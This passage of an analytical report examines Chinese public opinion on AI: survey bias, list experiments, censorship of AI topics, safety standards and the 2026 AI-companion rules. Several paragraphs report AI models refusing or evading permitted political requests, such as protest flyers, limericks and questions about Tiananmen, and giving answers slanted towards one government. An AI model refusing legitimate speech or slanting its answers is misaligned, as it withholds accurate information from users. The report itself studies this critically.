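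This could affect the findings about regulation. Across the seven countries, Lundgren and Tallberg compared people who had high education, high income and professional or managerial jobs with people who had none of these. The first group's preference for safety over innovation was 8.5 points weaker, and its preference for government over companies was 8.6 points stronger. The Chinese sample as a whole leans the same way. A survey that reached more villagers and factory workers might therefore find that the Chinese public has a stronger preference for safety and a weaker one for government control.

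Some of the difference between the elite and everyone else may instead be a difference between countries. The Chinese and Indian samples had the largest shares of well-educated, high-income people and also the weakest preference for safety. Comparing elite and other respondents within China would help settle this.

Inattention is a smaller problem. About 31% of the Chinese respondents failed a test of whether they had read a question to the end. Random answers make real preferences look weaker than they are, but the results changed little when Lundgren and Tallberg left out everyone who failed.

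### Hiding an opinion, and a way to measure it

Even a perfect sample would not help if people gave false answers. The economist Timur Kuran coined the term "preference falsification" for stating an opinion you don't hold because your true one feels unsafe or unwelcome. Fear of punishment is the obvious reason in China, but some respondents may also treat a survey as a test with right and wrong answers, according to China Leadership Monitor, a journal on Chinese politics. Respondents also can't tell who is behind an online questionnaire, or whether the government will see their answers.

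Respondents to the AI surveys had some reasons to answer cautiously. The students had to give their WeChat IDs to be paid. Lundgren and Tallberg told respondents in the survey's introduction that researchers at two Swedish universities were running it, which might have reassured some people and worried others.

A list experiment measures a group's opinion without requiring any individual to reveal theirs. Researchers divide respondents at random into two groups. One group reads a list of harmless statements, and the other reads the same list plus one sensitive statement. Each person reports how many statements they agree with, but not which ones. Because the groups are alike on average, any difference between their average counts must come from the added statement.

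Suppose the harmless list has three statements, and people who see it agree with 1.9 of them on average. People who see the same list plus the sensitive statement agree with 2.5. The difference is 0.6, so an estimated 60% of people agree with the sensitive statement, though nobody can tell whether a particular person who answered "two" does.

This protection makes the estimate much less precise. With 1,000 people in each group and a standard deviation of 1 in their counts, the 95% margin of error is

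1.96 × √(1/1,000 + 1/1,000) ≈ 0.088

or about 9 percentage points. The true figure could easily be anywhere from 51% to 69%. If the researchers had put the question directly to all 2,000 people and 60% had agreed, the margin would have been about 2 points. To get the same precision from a list experiment they would need roughly 33,000 people.

*When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) reviews 30 years of list experiments and describes the choice between direct questions and list experiments as a trade-off between bias and variance. A direct question gives a precise estimate that may be wrong, while a list experiment gives a less biased but much noisier one. If only 5% of people are hiding their opinion, a list experiment of ordinary size will probably not detect it. The review's averages are best quoted from its main table, because *Errata on Blair, Coppock and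 Moor (2020)* corrects ten misstated numbers in the text, though none of the corrections changes a conclusion.

Researchers also have to choose the harmless items carefully, because anyone who agrees with all or none of the statements on the longer list reveals their view of the sensitive one. Nicholson and Huang asked respondents how many of these people they trusted: neighbours, schoolmates or colleagues, drug users, and the police. Hardly anyone trusts drug users, so few respondents would have to report trusting the whole list.

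### How much do people hide about the government?

Published list experiments in China have dealt mostly with support for the government, and their results differ on how much of it is genuine. Wenfang Tang included one in the Chinese part of the World Values Survey in 2012–13, which interviewed a nationally representative sample face to face. Tang's experiment found almost no concealment, but later online experiments found much more.

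| Survey | Opinion | Direct question | List experiment | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang, 2012–13, face to face | Trusts the central government | 92% | 88% | 4 |
| Nicholson and Huang, 2018, online | Trusts the central government | 90.4% | 76.7% | 13.7 |
| Same survey | Trusts the local government | 72.3% | 67% | 5.3 |
| Same survey | Supports removing the presidential term limit | 59.6% | About 37% | 22.6 |
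| Online survey, June 2020 | Supports Xi Jinping's leadership | 94% | 65–70% | About 25–30 |
| Same survey | Thinks China's system of government is best | 86% | Just over 50% | About 35 |

The 2020 figures come from two surveys, in June and November, with about 2,000 respondents each. When asked directly, only 8% of people who said they wouldn't join a protest against the government gave fear as the reason. In the list version, nearly 40% of respondents indicated that fear kept them from protesting. The researchers regard their estimates of support for the government as upper limits, because some people may not trust even a list when answering online.

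Two other online studies that Nicholson and Huang cite found gaps of 25 and 28 points on trust in national leaders or the central government. Their own smallest gap, 5 points for local government, could easily be chance, because the uncertainty range around the 67% figure extends below 50%, which implies a margin of at least 17 points.

Several things could explain why Tang found so little exaggeration. Critics say that some of the harmless statements were too easy to verify, and that people in face-to-face interviews sometimes count on their fingers, which reveals their answers. Nicholson and Huang suggest that the subject may also have become more sensitive between 2012 and 2018. Online samples also contain more well-off people, who exaggerate most in Nicholson and Huang's data.

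Other methods have also found less concealment than the large online gaps imply. *In Government We Trust*, by Huang, Intawan and Nicholson, measured how quickly people associate the government with good or bad words, and found that the Chinese public has an automatic trust in government. But this automatic trust was unrelated to the trust that people reported, so the test doesn't show that any particular answer was honest. A quick positive response could also be a habit learned from fear.

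*In Search of Self-Censorship* (2020) tests for caution differently, by checking whether people skip questions about the regime more often than other political questions. It also cites experiments in which telling Chinese respondents that a survey had links to the Communist Party did not make their answers more politically correct. That could mean people aren't afraid, but it could equally mean they already assume the Party can see every survey.

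Another problem with using skipped questions to measure hidden opinions is that many people who hide their views give false answers instead. Li, Lü and colleagues (2026) compared earlier studies in *The shadow of social desirability bias* and found that richer, better-educated and urban people seldom skip sensitive questions but are more likely to answer them falsely. Poorer and less educated people skip more, perhaps because they don't understand the question.

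Together, the experiments make it very likely that direct questions exaggerate support for the central leadership, though by how much is uncertain. They also suggest that most people do trust the central government, since even the lower estimates are above half.

### Why these gaps don't carry over to AI polls

The students' 85% support for regulating AI may be somewhat inflated, but it would not be remarkable in a country where people could speak freely. In a 2022 American poll, where respondents had no comparable reason for fear, 82% of adults supported government regulation of AI. Other American polls with narrower questions found 70% and 55%. Taking 25 points off any Chinese poll result that suits the government would lower the students' figure to 60%, which may be too large a correction given the 2022 American result.

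The list experiments show why subtracting the same number of points from every survey result can't work. Nicholson and Huang found gaps of 5, 14 and 23 points on three questions in the same survey. A question about AI could have a gap of any of these sizes, or none.

The direction of the error can also be unclear. People who misreport their opinions need some idea of which answer is politically safe. That answer is obvious for questions about Xi's leadership, but official messages about AI praise both rapid development and safety, so they give little guidance to a respondent choosing between safety and innovation. The near-tie among Chinese respondents in the seven-country experiment could reflect their real preference or years of hearing that the country must have both.

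Falsification can also distort comparisons between groups. Li and colleagues re-examined the claim that expanding social welfare makes Chinese citizens trust local officials more. Answers to direct questions supported the claim, but in a list experiment the relationship disappeared and sometimes reversed. A finding that richer people in China are more relaxed about AI could be wrong for the same reason, if richer people are more careful about what they tell researchers.

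None of the AI surveys described here included a list experiment, so the following table is a judgement about where people are likely to conceal their views, based on the results of the political experiments. An experiment in Beijing supports the table's general order, since people there were more willing to reveal their true opinions on economic issues than on fundamental political ones.

| Subject of the question | Answer that probably feels safest | Likely concealment |
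|---|---|---|
| Excitement or nervousness about AI products | None in particular | Little |
| Whether AI might take one's job | None, unless the question blames the government | Little |
| Whether AI could threaten humanity | Unclear, as state media print both views | Little to moderate |
| Whether the government should regulate AI | Yes | Moderate |
| Cooperation with the United States | Whatever Beijing currently favours | Moderate, and changes with relations |
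| State surveillance, censorship of chatbots, military AI, trust in regulators | Approval of the government | High |

In the seven-country experiment, the strong Chinese preference for government over companies is the result most open to doubt on these grounds. The design protects respondents somewhat, because anyone who chooses a proposal from technology firms can say that its other features were better. They can't say this when the two proposals are otherwise identical.

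The students' main worry, surveillance and loss of privacy, is more credible than most of their answers because it wasn't the obviously safe answer. But the result doesn't show who they thought was watching them, since some may have been thinking of the police and others of advertising companies.

A list experiment could help here. Researchers might add a statement such as "the government uses AI to watch people too closely" to three harmless ones. They would need several thousand respondents for a useful estimate, and they might not get permission, because authoritarian governments tend to keep the most sensitive questions out of surveys. Even a successful experiment would reveal only opinions that people already hold but hide. It could not show what they would think if they had read the posts that censors deleted.

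## Which views are censored or go unspoken

People in China publicly debate whether AI will take their jobs or escape human control, but they rarely debate how their own police use AI. Censorship and caution each explain part of that difference, and a foreign reader usually can't tell how much.

### How an opinion gets filtered out

Chinese law makes companies responsible for what appears on their services. The Cybersecurity Law requires a platform that finds banned content to stop it spreading, keep a record and report it. Chatbot providers have had similar duties since 2023. According to the Jamestown Foundation, the Interim Measures on generative AI require providers and users to "adhere to core socialist values" and to prevent output that incites subversion, damages the national image or undermines national unity and social stability. Because these terms are broad and companies risk punishment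 for letting banned content through, they have good reason to delete more than the law requires.

Software deletes most of the censored material. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) describes AI tools that scan text, images and video first, and human reviewers who then decide the ambiguous cases. Nathan Law is a former Hong Kong legislator and democratic activist, so he is not a neutral source, but some of his examples are quite specific. In September 2025, a live microphone picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin talking about living to 150. A WeChat user then sent a colleague a private joke about immortality. The message disappeared from the sender's phone, and the colleague never received it.

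Platforms also filter the comments under a post, so the replies that remain are a poor sample of what readers thought. HRIC (2026), a monthly digest by the advocacy group Human Rights in China, gives an example from the World Cup. England beat France 6–4, a score that recalls June Fourth, the date of the 1989 Tiananmen massacre. A state television video about the match drew 197,000 likes but only 80 comments.

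Media companies also receive direct orders. China Digital Times, a site that archives censored material, has published 718 directives that the video platform LeTV received between 2017 and 2020. They show how detailed such orders can be, but they all predate ChatGPT, so they are weak evidence of what editors may publish about AI today.

Regulators punish accounts in campaigns. In April 2026 the CAC announced a four-month campaign against AI-made disinformation, harm to minors, distorted versions of classic texts and low-grade "digital swill" (CGTN, *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production*, 2026). By late July, platforms in Shanghai had removed more than 1.74 million AI-generated posts in about a month and penalised over 4,200 accounts (MLex, *China's financial hub intensifies AI cleanup, penalizes 4,200 accounts*, 2026). Much of the removed content was probably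 fake or obscene, and the totals don't show how much political opinion was also removed.

Some censorship campaigns target pessimism. Global Voices' *China’s Cyberspace Administration is suppressing ‘pessimistic and negative sentiments’ online* (2025) describes a two-month campaign in which even mocking "bizarre bosses" could count as negative sentiment. *Monthlong campaign launched to tackle AI misuse and misinformation* (Jiang, 2026) reports that the Cyberspace Administration's clean-up before the Spring Festival covered both AI misuse and the malicious incitement of negative feelings. A despairing post about AI could therefore break a general rule against negative sentiment.

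Users can't reliably predict what will be censored. HRIC cites a WeChat blogger who couldn't understand why harmless reader comments broke the rules, and a Communist Youth League video celebrating the Party's anniversary that Tencent's QQ Space apparently blocked. People who don't know what is banned tend to avoid more than they need to. Liu Shengyu, the DeepSeek engineer, broke off his passage on communism for fear of the censors, but Zhang found the essay still online five days later. Liu had cut more than the censors had, though nobody can know whether the essay would have stayed up with the missing lines.

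Others write in puns and code words. Law argues that this weakens censorship filters, because repression leaves the software few examples of dissent to learn from. The coded language also makes foreign research harder, because searches for the ordinary words miss it.

### Which AI topics are open

AI's effect on jobs is the most revealing topic, because people discuss it widely but the limits on discussion are still visible. An economics graduate, Elowen Wu, asked "Will I be replaced by AI?" on the platform Xiaohongshu and then discussed it on American public radio (Michigan Public's *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* (2026)). The Paper, a Shanghai news site, published an academic's call for a law to prevent mass unemployment, according to Trivium China's *Policy discourse signals growing worry about AI and jobs* (2026). The state-run *Workers' Daily*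 called for unions and workers' representatives to have a greater say, as Energy Connects' *AI Sparks Alarm in China With Call to Protect Worker Rights* reports. In ChinaTalk's *China on AI Job Loss*, users of the question-and-answer site Zhihu complain that employers risk little by sacking people without severance.

Companies say much less about jobs lost to AI. In DIGITIMES's *China bars AI as official reason for layoffs*, executives said that the authorities moved in late 2025 to stop firms from giving AI as a reason for layoffs. The Manila Times' *China Inc deploys 'quiet' layoffs as Beijing promotes AI adoption* (2026) describes how firms now try to cut staff without attracting notice. Company announcements are therefore nearly useless for counting jobs lost to AI. Workers who lose their jobs can still talk about it. *Workers in China worry over being replaced* (Chan and Fu, 2026) names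 a Beijing programmer, Fei Zhaojun, whose boss asked whether AI could soon replace human coders. Two weeks later, Fei and about 160 colleagues lost their jobs.

Tolerance seems not to extend to protest, though the best example is hearsay. In *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, Sheehan recounts hearing that taxi drivers in Wuhan had paralysed Baidu's robotaxis in 2024 by repeatedly hailing them and cancelling at the last minute. Sheehan found no trace of this "strike" online. It may have been a rumour, or censors may have removed every mention, which Sheehan thinks would be unusually thorough.

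Criticism of police AI by people in China is far harder to find, although the technology is not secret. HRIC reports that researchers at China's police university can tell which apps someone is using from a phone's faint electromagnetic signals, even if the phone is locked and offline. Detailed criticism comes mostly from abroad, for example in *The party's AI* (2025) by ASPI, an Australian think tank.

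Researchers at ASPI also showed an Alibaba model a photograph of a protest over human rights in Xinjiang, the home region of the mostly Muslim Uyghurs. The model described people "holding signs with incorrect statements", according to Inter Press Service's *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting* (2026). This single test of one model is evidence about the product's limits and doesn't show what people in China think of Xinjiang.

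Deepfakes and fraud are about the safest topics to discuss, because the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security campaign against them, as The Next Web's *China launches months-long campaign against AI misuse targeting deepfakes, fraud, and disinformation* (2026) reports. *China cracks down on AI-generated false military information* (Jiang, 2026) describes penalties for fabricated stories that, in the regulator's view, damaged the military's image. Critics of AI companies have to consider a campaign against "malicious hyping" of information about businesses, ordered in a notice that Sinocism translates in *Notice on Launching the "Clear and Bright"* (2026).

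| Topic | What people say openly | What seems closed | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction and loss of control | Scientists warn of both in the *People's Daily*; *Qiushi* printed the threat to human survival | Blaming the Party's own AI plans | Strong on openness; the limit is a guess |
| Deepfakes and fraud | Regulators, police and state media warn about them | Fakes of leaders, probably even as satire | Strong on openness; indirect on satire |
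| Layoffs caused by AI | Personal fears, complaints, proposals for new laws | Companies naming AI as the cause; organised protest | Fair for companies; hearsay for protest |
| State surveillance | Technical research, some of it by police academics | Arguments against police use | Mostly an absence, plus foreign reports |
| AI used against Uyghurs and dissidents | Hardly anything critical | Nearly all criticism | Clear rules and one chatbot test; few documented deletions |
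| Criticism of AI policy | Scholars dispute how strict the rules should be and whether China needs an AI law | Attacks on Party control; perhaps harsh posts about companies | Good for scholars; thin for everyone else |
| Military AI | Scholars propose limits on AI in nuclear command | Doubts about the army's own programmes | Thin; the known penalties concern invented stories |

### Is catastrophe safer to discuss than the state's own uses of AI?

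Zeng Yi has warned in the *People's Daily* that a badly designed superintelligence could bring catastrophe, but the central press does not seem to have published a comparable warning about police surveillance. Lack of interest is unlikely to explain the difference, since surveillance and loss of privacy were the elite students' main worry in 2024.

Whether a view is censored may depend less on its subject than on whom it blames. Workers can express fear of AI and newspapers can ask for better laws, but a strike or a company's frank announcement causes trouble. When the Party press writes about AI escaping control, its main examples are American models. Blaming the same danger on the government's drive to put AI into every industry would test a different limit on speech, and there is no good example of anyone doing so.

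A speaker's rank probably also affects whether a view is censored. Zeng runs an institute and has defended the same position for years. An anonymous user who wrote that studying is pointless because AI will kill everyone might be censored under the campaigns against pessimism.

A better test would collect posts about AI as they appear and check later which ones have disappeared. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts did this for other subjects in a 2013 study. They found that censors left much criticism of the government alone and concentrated on posts that might lead people to act together. That fits the pattern for layoffs, but the study predates the campaigns against gloom and most of today's automatic filtering.

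### Limits on researchers, civil society and critics abroad

Travel restrictions make it harder for some Chinese AI staff to share their views abroad. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that leading AI staff at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval before foreign trips (Bloomberg Law, *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms*, 2026). In September it reported that the requirement now covered the spouses and children of some executives, even for short trips. Newtalk (2026), a Taiwanese news site, relays Bloomberg's caution that this was not a complete ban and might not apply to every family. Both reports rest on anonymous sources, and ACS, the Australian computing society, notes that the first did not indicate how many people or which jobs were affected.

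Published rules in force since 15 September also allow the commerce ministry and other central departments to stop citizens from leaving China if they have broken export-control or technology-transfer rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. The main article, which Sinocism has translated, sets no maximum period for this. A citizen who commits offences abroad that harm national security can lose the right to leave again for six months to three years after returning.

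Song and Guan, writing for the Chinese law firm Han Kun, stress that the technology clause requires an actual violation, and that nobody may be kept in China solely because of their occupation or employer. If they are right, the approvals that Bloomberg describes must have some other basis, since those seem to depend on a person's occupation or employer. The approvals also predate the rules. Whatever their basis, an official who approves trips can influence which Chinese engineers foreigners meet, and an engineer who hopes to travel has a reason to avoid controversy.

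China also restricts how non-profits register and get funding. Under a law in force since 2017, a foreign non-profit must either register with the police and find an official Chinese sponsor, or have a Chinese partner file paperwork for each temporary activity. Chinese groups may not take funding from foreign non-profits that have done neither. Domestic associations also generally need an official sponsor to register. Concordia AI works on AI safety within these rules, but a group that wanted to campaign against police use of AI would have to find a government body willing to sponsor it.

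The Human Rights Foundation (HRF) statement *Asia-Pacific (China)* (2026) claims that the authorities have systematically silenced the independent groups, journalists, labour advocates and lawyers who challenge harms from AI. HRF is a campaigning organisation and gives no count of cases specific to AI. But the broader repression of lawyers and labour activists is well documented, and it probably extends to those who challenge harms from AI.

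Journalists have articles censored and are also denied access. According to HRIC, the Foreign Correspondents' Club of China found in its 2025 survey that members faced harassment and refusals on a growing range of topics, many of them not obviously sensitive. The survey covers foreign reporters, who can usually leave China. Chinese reporters face greater risks, and their experience is harder to document.

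Pressure also reaches critics outside China. HRIC describes research by the cyber-intelligence firm Graphika on Spamouflage, an influence operation linked to the Chinese government that circulated altered leaflets to disrupt events in the United States and Europe that were critical of the Party. None of these events is known to have been about AI, but a Chinese researcher overseas might still think of the leaflets, the new exit rules and any relatives at home before publicly criticising Beijing's use of AI.

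### When "safety" includes removing dissent

The political rules for AI are part of the same standards that cover privacy and fraud. In 2024 TC260 published a technical document listing more than 30 safety risks for generative AI. CSET notes that some, such as algorithmic bias, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement, are familiar everywhere. A national standard on the same subject took effect on 1 November 2025. Its English translation, CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), calls the contents "Basic Safety Requirements", though *anquan* in the Chinese title could equally mean "security".

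A draft standard on training data, also translated by CSET, again lists violations of "socialist core values" first, ahead of discrimination. The list is only for reference, but the requirements for a library of banned keywords are a binding part of the draft.

In rough outline, a developer removes forbidden material from the training data, tests the model on a bank of sensitive questions, and files the results with the CAC along with at least 10,000 "unsafe" keywords. According to China Media Project, the CAC mainly tests whether a model is likely to violate the Party's values. By this measure, a model would be unsafe if it accurately described the Tiananmen massacre and would pass if it changed the subject. A Chinese company's high safety score might therefore reflect either careful work on fraud and privacy or political obedience, and a foreign reader cannot tell which without separate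 results for each.

HRIC tested this in July 2026 on Kimi K3, Moonshot's new model. When asked to evaluate Xi or the Communist Party, or to explain what happened on 4 June 1989, the model's replies avoided the question and suggested another topic. When asked to evaluate Donald Trump, its reply was direct and detailed. The contrast is unlikely to be due to chance, but HRIC doesn't report how many times it asked, in which language, or whether it used Moonshot's own service or a downloaded copy, which runs without the service's filters.

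American models have a milder form of the problem. In March 2026, the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, asked eight American models and two from DeepSeek for protest flyers or satirical limericks about a leader or government. The models refused 34% of requests about Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey, but only 14% of those about Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States (*Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, 2026).

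The 34% is an average over five countries and ten models, so it is not a figure for China or any one company. It covers only the flyers and limericks, which make up at most 4,000 of about 13,500 responses. When the researchers asked for the models' opinions, refusal rates did not differ significantly between the two groups of countries. A limerick with no criticism counted as a refusal. The researchers sent all the requests in English, from an Australian internet address, to the underlying models rather than the chatbots, so chatbot users may see different results.

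The Board says it can't determine the cause, but one candidate is training data. Fortune (2026) describes a study in *Nature* which found that Chinese state media appears in training data and can influence models' answers about China. Researchers also found that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English. A diplomat who uses a chatbot to summarise Chinese opinion might therefore get a partly censored account, though neither study tested summaries.

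### The case for content control

Chinese officials mostly defend these rules as protection against real harm. AI makes it easy to fabricate reports of a disaster, impersonate a relative or flood a site with rubbish, and the CAC's campaign notices cite many such cases. Chen Yixin likewise defends the rules as protection against hostile forces. Chinese diplomats and legal scholars also appeal to "cyber sovereignty", the principle that each state may decide what is lawful online within its borders. In their view, foreigners who call this censorship are presenting their own politics as a universal standard.

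They defend the travel rules in a similar way. The CAC said the measures target people involved in illegal cross-border activity, not ordinary travellers (ABC News, *China can block citizens from leaving over national security*, 2026). Guo Yongliang, a professor at the China People's Police University, presented the regulation as better protection for citizens at a time of record border traffic, with more than 697 million entries and exits in 2025 (China Daily, *China issues new regulation on exit-entry administration*, 2026).

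Preventing harm is a good argument for restricting fraud and impersonation, as most governments do. It is a much weaker argument for banning damage to "the national image", because a true report of police abuse could cause such damage. Sovereignty may explain why Beijing has the authority to make such a rule, but even a legitimate rule can hide what people would otherwise say.

### How to mark a silence

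A negotiator who lists Chinese views on a proposal will find many groups with no recorded objection. Before writing "agrees" beside any of them, it is worth checking four things:

1. Has anyone in the group objected to something similar in public and kept their job, their account and their freedom?
2. Would an objection have stayed visible long enough for an outsider to find it?
3. Can the group organise, or does it consist of individuals who can only complain separately?
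4. Did its members know enough about the proposal to object?

If the answers are mostly yes, silence is weak evidence of agreement or indifference. If the answer to either of the first two questions is no, the right entry is "unknown". Each group should be marked separately for each subject, because the same people can be free to speak about one subject but not another.

| Group and subject | Evidence | How to read silence |
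|---|---|---|
| Senior scientists on loss of control | They disagree with each other in the Party press | Weak evidence of indifference |
| Company engineers on the AI race | Liu's essay stayed online, but was popular and hostile to American firms | Uncertain; unknown for views that favour those firms |
| Executives on their own models' dangers | Regulators approve their products and may control their travel | Unknown |
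| Workers on AI layoffs | Individuals complain by name; the only legal union federation is under Party leadership | Complaints count; the absence of protest does not |
| Uyghurs on police AI | No safe way to object inside China | Unknown |
| Lawyers and labour advocates on harms from AI | Long record of repression | Unknown |
| Officers on military AI | Hardly any public debate | Unknown |
| Chinese citizens abroad on the state's uses of AI | Some exiles speak; others have family at home or plan to return | Unknown for those who stay quiet |

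HRF is right that an absence of visible opposition does not mean consensus, but it does not mean hidden opposition either, so unknown views should not be counted as opposition. Asterisk, an American magazine, points out that for people who lived through the mass layoffs of the 1990s, optimism about AI and fear of it can look identical from outside. Someone who rushes to learn every new AI tool may be excited or afraid of losing a job.

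## How opinion reaches Chinese policymakers

People outside China's leadership can influence AI policy in several ways. Anyone may comment on a draft regulation, but the other routes mostly require a title, an invitation or a company large enough for officials to consult. Some routes can be traced in public documents from the first proposal to the final text, while others leave almost no public record.

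| Route | Who can use it | Record it leaves | Best sign that it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public comment on draft rules | Anyone | Draft and final texts, seldom the comments | The text changes in the way a known critic wanted |
| Expert drafts of a law | Legal scholars at leading institutions | Published drafts and articles | Distinctive provisions reappear in an official bill |
| Delegates' proposals | Members of the national legislature and its advisory body | Press reports, some official replies | A ministry adopts an idea it wasn't already pursuing |
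| Standards committees | Member companies, laboratories and institutes | Leadership lists, work plans, draft standards | A member's definition or test enters the standard |
| Confidential reports | Think tanks, state media, some academics | Almost none | A leader's written comment, if the author mentions it |
| Politburo study sessions | Specialists whom the leadership invites | A short official summary | Later documents adopt the lecturer's idea |
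| Company lobbying | Mostly large firms | Leaks and a few reported meetings | An official plan shrinks after the meeting |

### Scholars, delegates and private advice

Three groups of legal scholars have each drafted a national AI law. The two older groups, at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and the China University of Political Science and Law, gave more attention to extreme risks in early 2026. Concordia AI reports that the Academy's planned version 4.0 would require developers to monitor and try to prevent catastrophes from loss of control or cascading failures. The groups increasingly share personnel and ideas.

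The third draft came from Nanjing University in April. It is 13 pages long, while the others are about 30 pages each, because its lead author, Chen Kun, wants a short basic law with separate statutes for the details. According to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), the draft would prohibit "large-scale unlawful surveillance" and restrict the state's use of AI.

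None of these drafts has become law. The State Council announced plans for an AI law in 2023, but the legislature's later plans were vaguer, and two articles in state media in April 2026 argued against a comprehensive law for now. That November, officials promised legislation for AI's "whole life cycle", a phrase the scholars also favour. This is weak evidence that the scholars influenced them, because regulators were already using the phrase in the companion rules.

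Delegates to the National People's Congress (NPC), the legislature, and the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, an advisory body, make proposals when the two bodies meet each March. Several technology executives hold seats, and their proposals are fairly close to lobbying, though made in public. Gasgoo's *Lei Jun's Five Proposals* (2026) reports that Lei Jun, founder of the phone and car maker Xiaomi, submitted five recommendations in 2026 that dealt with humanoid robots and intelligent driving. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the cybersecurity company 360, asked for a national plan for the computing power that runs AI models, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese Tech Execs Propose Policies to Promote AI Use, Inference Computing Power*.

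It is hard to show that a delegate's proposal changed policy. Sixth Tone reports that Lei called in 2025 for a law against the misuse of deepfakes. Rules on labelling AI-generated content took effect that September, but the CAC had published a draft of them the year before. Ma Yide, another NPC deputy, proposed in 2026 that the government assess AI's effects on employment. *Two Sessions delegate proposes AI employment impact assessments* (2026) explains that the Party's plenum had already called for better employment assessments the previous October, and that the labour ministry had promised documents on AI and jobs in January. Ma's proposal may have given the ministry more support, but the subject was already on its agenda. NPC Observer's *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals* traces what happened to proposals from an earlier year.

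Confidential reports probably matter more than most other channels, but outsiders rarely see them. Think tanks, universities and the state news agency Xinhua send officials reports known as *neican* (内参, "internal reference"). An author hopes for a *pishi* (批示), a leader's written comment, which can prompt a ministry to act. Chinese universities often reward scholars who receive one, so a scholar's biography may mention that a report earned a *pishi* but not what it recommended, and outsiders don't learn about the reports that earned none.

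Politburo study sessions leave slightly more evidence. The public knows that Zheng Nanning briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, but official summaries of these sessions focus on what Xi says. Even if a later policy matched Zheng's views, that wouldn't prove he influenced it, since the leadership might have invited him because it already shared them.

Companies also lobby in private, and China has no public register of lobbyists. The Commerce Ministry reportedly met three developers in July 2026, which gave them a chance to object to limits on releasing models. Open-weight models continued to come out afterwards. The companies may have persuaded the ministry not to restrict releases, or it may never have intended to.

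### A seat on the standards committee

Technical standards give experts a more reliable way to influence policy. *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) describes how regulators write fairly general rules and leave the definitions and tests to standards bodies. An engineer who has no say over a regulation may therefore help decide what it means in practice.

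TC260 set up a dedicated AI safety working group, WG9, on 20 March 2026. Before that, a group that also handled quantum computing and other new technologies did most of its AI safety work. Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory chairs WG9. The four vice-chairs come from:

- CNCERT, the national cybersecurity emergency team
- CAICT, the telecommunications ministry's think tank
- the Third Research Institute of the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police
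- the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center, which foreign analysts widely link to the Ministry of State Security

A scientist leads the group, but people from state bodies serve alongside the chair. None of the five works for a company, a consumer organisation or a trade union. Ordinary membership is somewhat broader. AI Safety in China reports that Concordia AI, an organisation concerned with catastrophic risk, has joined, which gives it a place in the drafting process.

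Access did not immediately put frontier risks on the agenda. At the group's first meeting, Zhou called for anticipating these risks. Four days later, TC260 published its priorities for 2026: security grading for AI applications, a way to assess companies' security capabilities, human-like companions, agents, guardrails and data protection. None of the headings mentions loss of control, though the work on agents may cover part of it. A 90-page TC260 report on agents deals mainly with problems such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, but it also proposes limits on autonomy and ways for people to intervene.

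### The companion rules, clause by clause

The rules on human-like AI companions are the best recent case for studying influence, because both the draft and the final text are public. On 27 December 2025, the CAC invited comments by email or post until 25 January 2026, but did not promise to publish or answer them. The final rules appeared on 10 April and took effect on 15 July. The comparison below uses the Chinese draft and the law firm City-Yuwa's full Japanese translation of the final text (2026).

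| Subject | Draft | Final | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Services that imitate people and interact emotionally | Only "continuous" emotional interaction; tutoring, customer service and work assistants are otherwise exempt | Looser |
| Stated aims | Include preventing "abuse and loss of control" | That phrase is gone | Looser |
| Political content | Bans threats to national security, ethnic unity and public order | Adds subversion, separatism, "historical nihilism" and breaches of core socialist values | Tighter |
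| Emotional dependence | Bans manipulation and damage to relationships | Also bans pandering to users until they become dependent | Tighter |
| Choice of training data | Must fit socialist values and reflect traditional Chinese culture | Must be lawful and fit socialist values | Looser |
| Training on users' chats | Needs each user's separate consent | Needs separate consent only for sensitive personal information | Looser |
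| Monitoring users | Assess emotions and dependence | Identify safety risks | Looser |
| Suicide and self-harm | A human takes over the chat; the provider alerts a guardian or emergency contact | The provider offers help and alerts the contact | Looser |
| Registration | Guardian or emergency contact for minors and older people | Age and contact information for users generally | Tighter |
| Minors | Companionship allowed if a guardian consents | No virtual relatives or partners under 18; parental consent for other companion services under 14 | Mostly tighter |
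| Minors' chat records | Guardians may demand deletion | No such right for guardians | Looser |
| Older users | No imitation of their relatives | Risk warnings and help instead of a ban | Looser |
| Long sessions | After two hours, a prompt to take a break | Every two hours, a reminder to watch the time | Looser |
| Serious risks | Restrict service, keep records, tell the authorities | Restrict service and keep records | Looser |
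| Penalties | Warnings, correction orders, suspension | Adds fines of up to 100,000 yuan, or 200,000 if someone's life or health suffers | Tighter |

"Historical nihilism" is the Party's term for accounts of history that undermine its own. The "loss of control" in the draft's aims probably meant companion services becoming hard to control, not a superintelligence escaping.

Some important duties barely changed. A service with a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users must still undergo a safety assessment, and providers must still tell users they are talking to an AI and let them leave easily.

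### Whose comments changed the text?

The clause on training data most clearly matches what companies wanted. Existing standards let providers train on users' chats unless users opted out. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* warned that requiring separate consent would make such data almost impossible to obtain. In February, Singer and Sheehan called the provision a prime candidate for softening or removal, and their prediction proved correct in the final text. But if foreign analysts could foresee the change, officials might have made it without hearing from any company, because the CAC already knew how companies trained their models.

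The removal of the human takeover clause is harder to attribute. A service with millions of users would need trained staff at all hours, so companies had good reason to object. Jeremy Daum, a scholar of Chinese law, objected that a stranger suddenly entering what the user thought was a private conversation could make a crisis worse. Dropping the clause satisfied both concerns. AI Safety in China attributes the softer provisions mainly to the difficulty of applying the originals at scale, which is plausible, but the provisions themselves don't show which argument prevailed.

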